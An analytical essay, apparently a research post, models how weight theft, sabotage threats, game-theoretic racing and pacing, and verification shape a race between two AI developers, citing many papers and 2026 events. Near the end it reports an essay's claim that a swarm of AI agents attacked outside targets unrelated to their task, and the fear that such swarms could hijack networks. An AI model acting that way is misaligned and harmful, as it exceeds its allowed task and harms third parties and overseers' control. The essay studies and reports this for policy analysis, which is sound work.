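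The atomic spies show both sides of the argument. Ted Hall, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944, partly so that it wouldn't face blackmail after the war. More than fifty years later, Hall suggested that a continued American monopoly might have led to atomic war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes, however, that Stalin refused in 1948 to support a North Korean invasion of the South but agreed in 1950, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the United States.

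*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that people who care about safety should oppose AI espionage even if they don't mind which project wins. It argues that spying narrows the lead, shows rivals how close they are and makes them more hostile. For example, the discovery in 1946 that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. The paper notes that a closer race can be safer in the model by Stafford and colleagues, but argues that the added hostility is likely to matter more.

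In that model, raising a follower's enmity from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the disaster risk it will accept for the same chance of winning, so a small rise in hostility could do a lot of harm. Security wouldn't prevent all of that hostility, since a failed theft attempt also angers the victim.

The study also warns that secrecy tends to outlast its purpose and can make dangerous AI harder to understand. Measures against spies can backfire. The United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

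### Whom the security keeps out

If X's security works, a few people may control the only superintelligence, and they could use it to seize power at home, as Katzke and Futerman warn.

Kokotajlo, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), expected AGI to stay secret by default for some months, known only to leadership, security staff and a few teams. Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for 3 to 9 months before it was announced, about as long as X needs for both steps. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a wholly secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely but plausible, partly because AI workers could make large projects much easier to hide.

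The Manhattan Project's security hid it from the Axis powers, the American public and most politicians, but not from the Soviet Union. According to the study of the atomic spies, General Groves was particularly worried that Congress might cut off its funding. Similar security at X could keep out the people who might restrain X while still letting Y in.

Theft is a poor remedy for this because it gives the model to Y's leaders, who may be no more accountable than X's. Open research would let many more people check what X is doing. *total research transparency would be nice* points out that competitors' researchers have the expertise and incentive to expose a company that breaks the rules. They could do that without the weights.

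### When each side is right

Habryka is right about thieves with few chips. A thief with a twentieth of X's compute would have less than a 1% chance of overtaking X, even if each side kept the same pace through both steps. If Y has half of X's compute, the theft gives it a 17% chance of overtaking X, and Levin's case for security is much stronger. But his case weakens again if Y could soon build a similar model itself, because X then has little lead to protect.

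Enmity between the rivals also matters. If X thinks a safe victory by Y would be almost as good as its own, X could agree to share access without losing much. Theft does the most harm between rivals who dread each other's victory, and these rivals are also the least likely to agree to share.

Levin's argument also requires X to start protecting its weights early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protecting research secrets could take years of preparation. If protecting weights from states does too, X would have to begin long before it has a near-automated AI researcher.

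Finally, the effect of better protection depends on what Y can still see. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that accurate news about a rival calms a race when the two sides are far apart, and security helps keep them far apart. X could therefore protect its weights but still let Y count its chips and follow its progress. But a little openness may not be enough. Clark quotes a finding from *Racing to Ruin* that when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each waits to see the other stop before stopping itself. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

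## Would the side that fears losing attack instead?

A leader that protects its weights keeps its lead only if the follower doesn't attack it. Y expects to lose even with the stolen model, so it might do better to slow X down by hacking its training runs, cutting its power supply or bombing its data centres. X could do the same to Y, and has a new reason to after the theft.

### A promise the leader can't make binding

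War destroys things both sides want, so there is nearly always a peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side has an incentive to hide or exaggerate its strength, so they disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a side will later have no reason to keep the deal it offers now.

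Suppose, with invented numbers, that X and Y are dividing a future worth 100, of which 2 comes before superintelligence and 98 after it. If they fight now, Y has a 40% chance of winning everything, but each side loses 20 from the war. Y can then expect 20 and X can expect 40. A peaceful split of 30 for Y and 70 for X would be better for both. But once X has superintelligence, it has nothing to fear from Y and might leave Y only 5. X can hand over at most 2 beforehand, so Y would get at most 7 from peace. That is less than the 20 it expects from war, so Y attacks.

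Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traces such wars to large, rapid shifts in power. If X's advantage took decades to build, the years beforehand might be worth 40 instead of 2, and X could pay Y in advance. But on Levin's central figures, X has only 8 months.

X could try to bind itself in advance. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that the United States could write a rule into its models' specifications, the documents that set out how they should behave. The models would have to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and would have to block any attempt to build a successor without the rule. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also considers such a rule, along with hardware that would keep AIs from having certain capabilities. Delaney doubts that anything the United States did beforehand would really bind it, since international pressure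 would no longer work on it. Y could test its stolen copy for the rule, but that wouldn't show whether X's next model had it.

### What an attack is worth to each side

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines what might push states into preventive war over AGI. We can roughly estimate how much risk of war Y would accept by doing the break-even calculation from Y's side. We assume a 20% risk of disaster whoever wins, and count a major war as 0, the same as a disaster.

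Suppose sabotage would halve X's speed for the rest of the race. If Y has the stolen model, its estimate of its own chance rises from 6% to 20%, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.22. The attack is worthwhile for Y if the chance of it starting a major war is below 45%. The same calculation gives these limits for other cases:

| Y's compute | Without the theft | With the theft |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of X's | 38% | 45% |
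| Half of X's | 50% | 43% |

Delaney points out that a follower that can keep stealing weights may never fall far behind, in which case it has no need to attack. The table supports this only for a follower with a lot of compute. If Y has half of X's chips and a copy of X's model, it already has a 28% chance of winning, so it has more to lose from a war. If Y has only a fifth of X's chips, stealing the model makes sabotage more attractive, because Y could use the time it gained for the two steps instead of spending much of it catching up.

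These limits hold only if sabotage works and keeps working. If it has only a 50% chance of slowing X down, the 45% limit falls to 29%. If it stops X once, for 6 months, Y's chance of winning rises only from 6% to about 9%, and the limit falls to about 15%. To do better, Y would have to keep attacking, and each attack could start a war.

The limits also depend on how much Y fears losing. If Y valued X's safe victory at 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would accept only a 12% risk of war to halve X's speed. Delaney argues that losing might be less bad than it looks, because even if the United States could overthrow China's government, the harm to itself, such as lost trade, might outweigh the gains.

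X gains less from attacking because it is already likely to win, but an attack would give it more time. Suppose X runs at half speed, which cuts its disaster risk to 10%. If Y has stolen a copy of X's AI, X sees an 11% chance that Y overtakes it, so X's expected payoff is 0.81. If X destroyed Y's compute, it could run at half speed without fear of being overtaken, and its expected payoff would be 0.90. X would therefore accept up to a 10% risk of war, compared with about 1% if Y had no copy. If each side's second step takes as long as its first, the limit is 18%.

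So the theft can make X about ten times as willing to risk war, and X has the most to gain from attacking if it wants to be careful. But bombing a nuclear power's data centres could easily carry a risk of war above 10%. A cyberattack is more likely. In *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks after China steals Agent-2, but they do little damage because China has already moved many of its chips to a heavily secured site cut off from outside networks.

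Each side's temptation also feeds the other's, as with Schelling's householder and burglar.

### Attacking on suspicion

Y doesn't know how far X has got. If Y waits 6 months before attacking, it should put the chance that X already has superintelligence by then at 26%. If it attacks now, X may turn out to have been years away from superintelligence, or willing to stop.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study this kind of uncertainty in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state chooses whether to invest in weapons that will make it much stronger later. If its rival can see the investment, and the shift in power would be worth a war to prevent, the state expects an attack and doesn't invest. If the rival can't see it, the state is tempted to invest in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion. The rival attacks when the probability that the state is investing, multiplied by the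 harm the rival would suffer as a result, exceeds the cost of war. If that harm is three times the cost of war, any probability above one in three is enough.

The model explains how a state can be attacked for weapons it isn't building. Debs and Monteiro apply it to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq no longer had the weapons programmes that the United States suspected, but it couldn't prove this. X would find it equally hard to prove that it wasn't training its next AI model.

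*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, published in December 2025, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about visibility. It assumes that the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI has automated most of AI research. It predicts that, without international coordination, a race between superpowers will end in one of three ways: one of them permanently dominates the world, humans lose control of the AI, or a laggard attacks and starts a major war. The laggard attacks if progress is predictable or the leader fails to hide its work well enough, because the laggard can then see that it is going to lose and has one last chance to prevent it.

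The two predictions differ because the leader behaves differently in each model. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the leader holds back to avoid an attack if its rival can see what it is doing. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the leader keeps racing. Visibility is therefore dangerous if X would rather risk a war than stop. X might take that risk because it also fears what Y would do with superintelligence.

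Countries outside the race could try to slow it without fighting. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* mentions that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold what AI developers need from the chip supply chain, but predicts that superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. A delay of a few years would be very long in Levin's scenario, but an embargo wouldn't affect the chips X already has, which are enough for both steps.

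The two sides may not even agree on how superintelligence would change the military balance. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American national security figures and found nobody who was confident of predicting this. The paper gives the example of submarines, which protect a nuclear deterrent because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the world would have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol. A rival that expected this would have reason to act well before anyone could find its submarines.

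Pruet and colleagues also list the amount of compute needed to reach key levels of AI as an open question that affects the incentive to strike first. If X needs most of its chips to build superintelligence, destroying its data centres could delay it for years, but if X needs only a tenth of them, it could probably recover with the chips that survived.

Uncertainty can also cause war through Fearon's other mechanism, disagreement about who would win. Both sides might expect to win because AI is harder to count than missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

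### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the temptation to sabotage a rival could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Because every state knows this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this position because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. They want to make it more stable through agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and ways for states to check on each other.

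Critics most often object that the threat has no clear trigger. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by degrees, and Delaney makes the same argument. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that it doesn't yet meet them.

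Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI research that runs without humans is a usable red line. They add that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is.

X's model is on the permitted side of this line, since people still do a tenth of the work. X could raise the AI's share from 90% to 95% and then 98% without giving Y an obvious moment to act. A vague threat may deter a sudden dash, but it works less well against small steps, because Y has to decide each time whether one more step is worth a confrontation.

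Y may also fail to see what X is doing. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that fully automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Levin's 8 months would leave Y time to attack if it noticed that they had begun.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible even if Y sees everything. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that a state can't easily bury them. Hardening them takes time and money, which also slows the project.

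Both points seem right, but they apply to different kinds of attack. One successful hack could ruin a training run and delay X by some months, but the earlier calculation shows that a single short delay gains Y little. To keep X slow for the rest of the race, Y would have to attack many sites repeatedly.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a further objection: the worst that sabotage can do is stop a state's project, and giving in to the threat stops it too, so the state might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states may race anyway, but argue that the threat would still make them spend resources on protection and push them towards less dangerous methods. The objection is weaker if Y offers to hold back too, because X then gets something for stopping that it wouldn't get by waiting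 for the attack. In Levin's scenario, that offer would have to cover the stolen model.

The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. MAIM depends on both sides being able and ready to strike first. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could set off an attack. The leader would also have a reason to hurry, because it could block any later attack once it got through the vulnerable period. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, whatever doctrine states adopt. They warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it had no way to disrupt or steal a rival's work.

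They are right that Y would be tempted to attack under any doctrine. But a public doctrine of sabotage makes it easier for Y's leaders to justify an attack to people at home, and harder for them to hold back once they have made a threat.

Sabotage can also spur a rival on. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. The cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which became public in 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but X or Y might.

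Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expects this, there is a 60% chance that it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does attack, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The same figures give a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

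Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and spread out and protect their data centres so that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and don't try to limit the pace of progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that a rival never faces a single moment when it must act or lose. Small steps are much less reassuring on Levin's timetable, where the whole transition takes 8 months. Building the protection may even give Y a reason to attack before it is finished.

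### Why both sides might sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation by both produces the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. The invented payoffs below have the same structure:

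| | Y cooperates | Y sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **X sabotages** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition can sustain cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. With the payoffs above, it can do so if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But if sabotaging a cooperative rival could win a wonder weapon, and the payoff for doing so rose from 5 to 20, the chance of another round would have to be at least 89%. X and Y can't count on that when they are two steps from superintelligence. A preemptive strike makes cooperation even harder if it leaves the victim unable to punish the attacker.

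In Root's last extension, dangers such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to others build up as the race goes on, which can make cooperation possible. In the example, if every act of sabotage also added a shared danger that lowered each side's payoff by more than 1, both would do better to cooperate. This works only if both governments believe in the danger and think it comes from their own conduct as well as their rival's.

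### What players do in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which simulates races like this one, run between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 players form four teams, which play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort, partly in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often with dice.

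Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the side that was behind attacked in "quite a few games" to keep the leader from reaching the most advanced AI, but they don't give an exact number. These were often cyberattacks, and players mostly used military force near the end. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's leading chip factories by force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. After watching these games, the facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI.

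Theft of weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Late in the game, one side was often ahead in AI and the other in hacking. A successful theft in the last turn then immediately changed the race. Sometimes it led to more attacks, sometimes it led to negotiations, and sometimes both sides went on to deploy their AI. This fits the calculation above, in which a stolen model can make an attack more or less attractive.

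The games are weak evidence of how often real states would attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped design the games, ran them and summarised them partly from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43. They acknowledge that the facilitators may have steered the stories. Most players came from circles interested in AI and its risks, and none had to live with the results of a war. Military and cyber power counted towards winning, and each game had a final turn, so players had no reason to fear what a rival might do afterwards.

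How the players handled AI safety is more informative, because their backgrounds should have made them unusually careful. In almost all the games, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait for safety reasons, and no team chose to wait.

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. It used them to explore what governments, companies and AIs might plausibly do next, so they have the same weakness as evidence of how often a losing side would attack. In the scenario, the theft leads to cyberattacks and to both countries moving forces around Taiwan, but not immediately to war.

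## Can the two sides slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that it would be very hard to get an enforceable agreement. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote them at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, the first of two 2026 papers about when rivals slow down even though nobody can force them to.

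### If stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* describes two equal firms that develop the same technology. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops can't start again.

Suppose first that each firm knows the other is rational and sees immediately when the other stops. Once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm left developing alone would rather stop too. Either firm can therefore stop and count on the other to follow, so the race ends in time.

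Slowing down together is harder when each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's work remains dangerous in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, both firms may race forever if the average delay in noticing is more than 15 time units. That limit is generous, since a race in this example lasts only one time unit on average before disaster.

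The limits are much tighter if each firm suspects that the other might never stop. In the example with an average delay of 4 time units, if a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below 7%, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. Between 7% and 30%, the firms may either stop together immediately or race forever. Above 30%, stopping first is better than racing forever, which limits how likely an endless race can be.

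The next table shows why faster detection can at first make things worse when trust is low. It lists what each course of action is worth, by the paper's formulas, to a firm that sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. On this scale, current profits that continue safely forever would be worth 10.

| Average delay | Stop at an agreed moment | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Race forever |
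|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The first two columns assume that a willing rival stops at the agreed moment, and the third assumes that it stops as soon as it notices.

When news takes 4 time units to arrive, the firm does best to stop as agreed, because waiting for proof that its rival has stopped would be slow and dangerous. When news takes 1 time unit, waiting for proof is better. But the rival reasons the same way, so both keep racing while they wait. Neither will stop first, because that is worse for it than racing on. When news takes half a time unit, stopping first is better than racing forever, so a firm that expects its rival to keep waiting will stop on its own.

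The switches come at average delays of about 2.3 and 0.56 time units. Between those delays, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Even below 0.56, the stop is fragile at this level of trust. At a delay of 0.5, the chance that two willing firms race forever can be as high as 90% under the paper's formula. With 50% trust, that chance is below 1%.

Low trust is enough here only because stopping safely is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Suppose the firms cared less about the future and the risk were lower, so that stopping was worth 2 and racing still 1.18. They would then need about 35% trust even with instant detection, compared with 5% in the original example.

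The model also assumes that stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a variation in which existing technology stays dangerous. In that case, only a rising risk can end the race, because a firm gains nothing by stopping if the risk is high but no longer growing. The theft moves X and Y towards this case, since X can stop its own work but can't do anything about the copy Y already has.

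### Slowing to the speed of safety work

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, lets the firms slow down and speed up again. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, in between. There is no risk until either firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, after which a disaster can strike at any time. Pacing means both firms advance at speed *g*.

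A firm's profits are proportional to e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1 if both firms race and *g*(α − β) = 0.5 if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 to growth. If the disaster rate is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together when that rate is above 0.5.

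Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races no matter what. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α = 1 in growth but avoids the risk for as long as it stays ahead. That is worthwhile if the disaster rate is above 1. So below 0.5 the firms can only race, and above 1 a race by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, they may pace or race depending on what each expects of the other, as in a trust dilemma. (These results are for firms that look only at the current state of the race, without regard to how it got there.)

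The speed of safety research matters a great deal. With a disaster rate of 0.75:

| Speed of safety research (*g*) | Only racing below | Only pacing above | Result at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Only racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Only pacing |

Faster safety research favours pacing, because the firms don't have to slow down as much. A higher disaster rate also favours it. Firms that think the danger is modest will race, and since they count only their own lost profits, they may consider a danger modest when everyone else would not.

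The firms can also wait too long to slow down. If they are already ahead of safety research, they have to pause until it catches up, and the danger remains during the pause. With a disaster rate of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, which the paper uses in several examples, a pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 0.085 time units. If one time unit is the 8 months that X needs for both steps, that is less than three weeks. If the pause would have to be longer, the firms do better to race, although pacing themselves from the start would have been better still.

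In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it draws level, while the leader waits for it. X is unlikely to agree to that if it dreads Y's victory. But the model gives both firms the same top speed, and Y has only a fifth of X's chips. If Y's top speed is 0.2 and safety research advances at 0.5, X can keep pace with safety research and still pull away from Y, without any agreement. However, X can't be sure Y is that slow.

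### How long can progress stay hidden?

So far, each firm has been able to see how advanced the other is. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's new models become visible only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm can then cheat by speeding up in secret, and its rival responds by racing once it finds out.

In the same example, with a disaster rate of 0.75, a firm's profits grow at 0.5 if it and its rival both pace. If the firm cheats, its profits grow at 1.5 while the rival is still pacing, which leaves 0.75 after subtracting the disaster rate. Once the rival can respond and both race, profits grow at 1, which leaves 0.25. Compared with pacing, cheating therefore gains the firm 0.25 while it stays hidden and loses it 0.25 afterward, so a longer lag makes cheating more worthwhile.

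With a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. Cheating with a lag of *L* is worth 0.444 − 0.081 × e^(−2.25*L*). The two are equal when e^(−2.25*L*) is 0.55, so pacing survives only if the lag is at most 0.266.

The time unit has no fixed length, but all the rates are per unit, so they have to fit the length chosen. If a unit is a year, the limit is just over 3 months, the chance of disaster in the first year of a race is 53%, and a firm values profits a year away at only 5% of the same profits now. If a unit is 8 months, the limit is 2.1 months, and the 53% and 5% apply to 8 months instead of a year. By the time the limit is reached, the cheat has gained about a quarter of a capability step.

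The limit changes quickly with the danger:

| Disaster rate | Longest lag, in time units | In months, if a unit is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 4.9 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The limit also depends on patience. With a discount rate of 1.5 instead of 3 and a disaster rate of 0.75, it is about 5 months.

Kokotajlo thought a new capability typically stays secret for 3 to 9 months. Most of that range would be too long for pacing to survive in this example, so the two sides would need some way to see each other's internal AI models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies. In the model, a hidden AI causes no risk until its developer deploys it. This is optimistic, because X's most dangerous AI may be one that it only ever uses for its own research.

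### What a stolen copy does to the lag

When Y steals X's weights, it sees X's progress without any lag, but only up to that day. In the 2.1-month example, Y would need to see X's progress again at least every two months to be sure that X wouldn't gain from cheating.

Lasting access to X's systems would also make cheating less attractive, because Y could take whatever X had built in secret. If Y catches up by copying X's hidden model as soon as it learns of the cheating, the longest lag at which pacing survives under the formula rises from 2.1 to 4.9 months. This is perhaps the best argument for Habryka's idea that major nations should have access to each other's models.

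The theft makes it harder for X to judge Y's progress. Y has no reason to release a stolen model, so X can learn little from Y's public models about what Y has or how Y is using it. The lag before X finds out could last as long as Y keeps quiet. Fear of a theft has much the same effect, since X then has to allow for a hidden copy whether or not one exists. X is likely to respond by tightening its security and publishing less, which lengthens the lag for Y too.

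X also has little reason to think that a rival who has just stolen its weights will keep a promise X can't check.

### What the two sides could check

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, because they don't yet exist. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. But work on some of these tools is more advanced than on others.

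Counting chips is the most developed way to check that both sides are slowing down. Outsiders can already estimate who has how many chips from sales and other records, but their ranges are wide, especially for smuggled chips. Two governments that declared their chips and let inspectors check them could get much more accurate counts.

Electricity use offers a rough check on the chip count. A hundred thousand leading chips and their cooling draw well over 100 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment this requires are hard to hide from satellites. The same number of chips is easier to hide when spread across many small sites. Power use also reveals almost nothing about what the chips are doing, because they draw about as much power for safety tests as for training the next model.

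Inspections can fill that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He calls this the key step in making any promise to pace verifiable. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving them all the access an employee would have, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

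Even when a company cooperates, its speed is hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic. If X promised to go at half speed, evaluators as unsure as METR was could hardly tell whether it had kept the promise.

The share of compute that goes to safety is the hardest to check. Inspectors could read records of which jobs ran on which chips, but they would also have to decide what each job was for. Training that makes a model follow instructions better, for example, may improve both its safety and its usefulness. A limit on all the compute a company uses for AI research would avoid much of this problem. The AI Futures Project prefers this limit to Amodei's suggestion of blocking models that pass a capability threshold without better safety and security.

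These methods also differ in how fast they work. Buying and installing chips takes months, so a chip count could reveal a build-up in time. Moving chips from safety work to capability research may take only a day and wouldn't be visible from outside, so catching it within 2.1 months requires someone inside.

X therefore has the easier task, since an accurate count of Y's chips would largely reassure it. Y needs to know that X is holding back from something it could easily do, so Y has to see how X uses its chips. X would probably refuse to let Y's own inspectors in, because Y has just stolen its weights.

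If talks begin in a crisis, there will be no time to develop anything better. The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* expects that there will be no multiyear process to set up a technical bureaucracy for this, so governments will have to use whatever they have.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader shares older discoveries if the follower stops its own research. The follower has less to inspect because it can see whether the discoveries keep coming, but the leader still has to check that the follower has stopped. The International Atomic Energy Agency, after which their paper is named, also combines sharing with inspection, helping countries with peaceful nuclear technology and inspecting their facilities to make sure they aren't building bombs.

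The deal in Stafford and Trager's example works only when Y is two discoveries behind X. A theft that brings Y from three behind to two therefore gives X a reason to share, but a theft that brings Y from two behind to one ruins the deal.

X also has less to offer once Y has its weights. Y still lacks the know-how, including methods for making the next model safe. X would lose little by sharing those methods, since a disaster caused by Y's AI would hurt X too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. But some safety methods also make models more useful, and X would have to withhold those or accept that Y gets stronger.

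### The slowdowns and declarations of 2026

In an essay published in September, after the employees' statement, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. After the evaluators, the next step in the plan is common limits among companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law stands in the way. The step after that is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

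OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan. Elon Musk did too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding capabilities while research continues would make pacing harder, because the lag between internal and public models would grow.

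Governments were less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. But the two countries have taken a small step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

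This second essay, published on November 30, came with a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

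Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it starts. It adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which it attributed to the need to protect its weights from theft. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had doubted that a developer would pause its research to install better security. Anthropic has at least delayed a training run for that purpose, although its other research continues.

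The delay may achieve little because that research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. If this is right, safety work would gain little extra time before dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic would also lose less of its lead than Amodei suggests.

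Lifland rates the waiting periods more highly. A company that observed the 14-day wait throughout the take-off would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates of the resulting delays are about 2 months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for office work, assuming the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

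In Levin's scenario, X would wait once, between its two steps. A wait of two and a half months would raise X's estimate of Y's chance of overtaking it from 2% to about 4%. If Y waited as long between its own steps, the estimate would stay at 2%, because adding the same delay to both sides doesn't change who finishes first. A joint waiting period is therefore one of the least risky forms of restraint for X, if X can tell whether Y is waiting too.

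International declarations have so far committed their signatories to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web, they promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but did not agree on deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Y might learn from an incident warning that something had gone wrong at X, but not that X had sped up.

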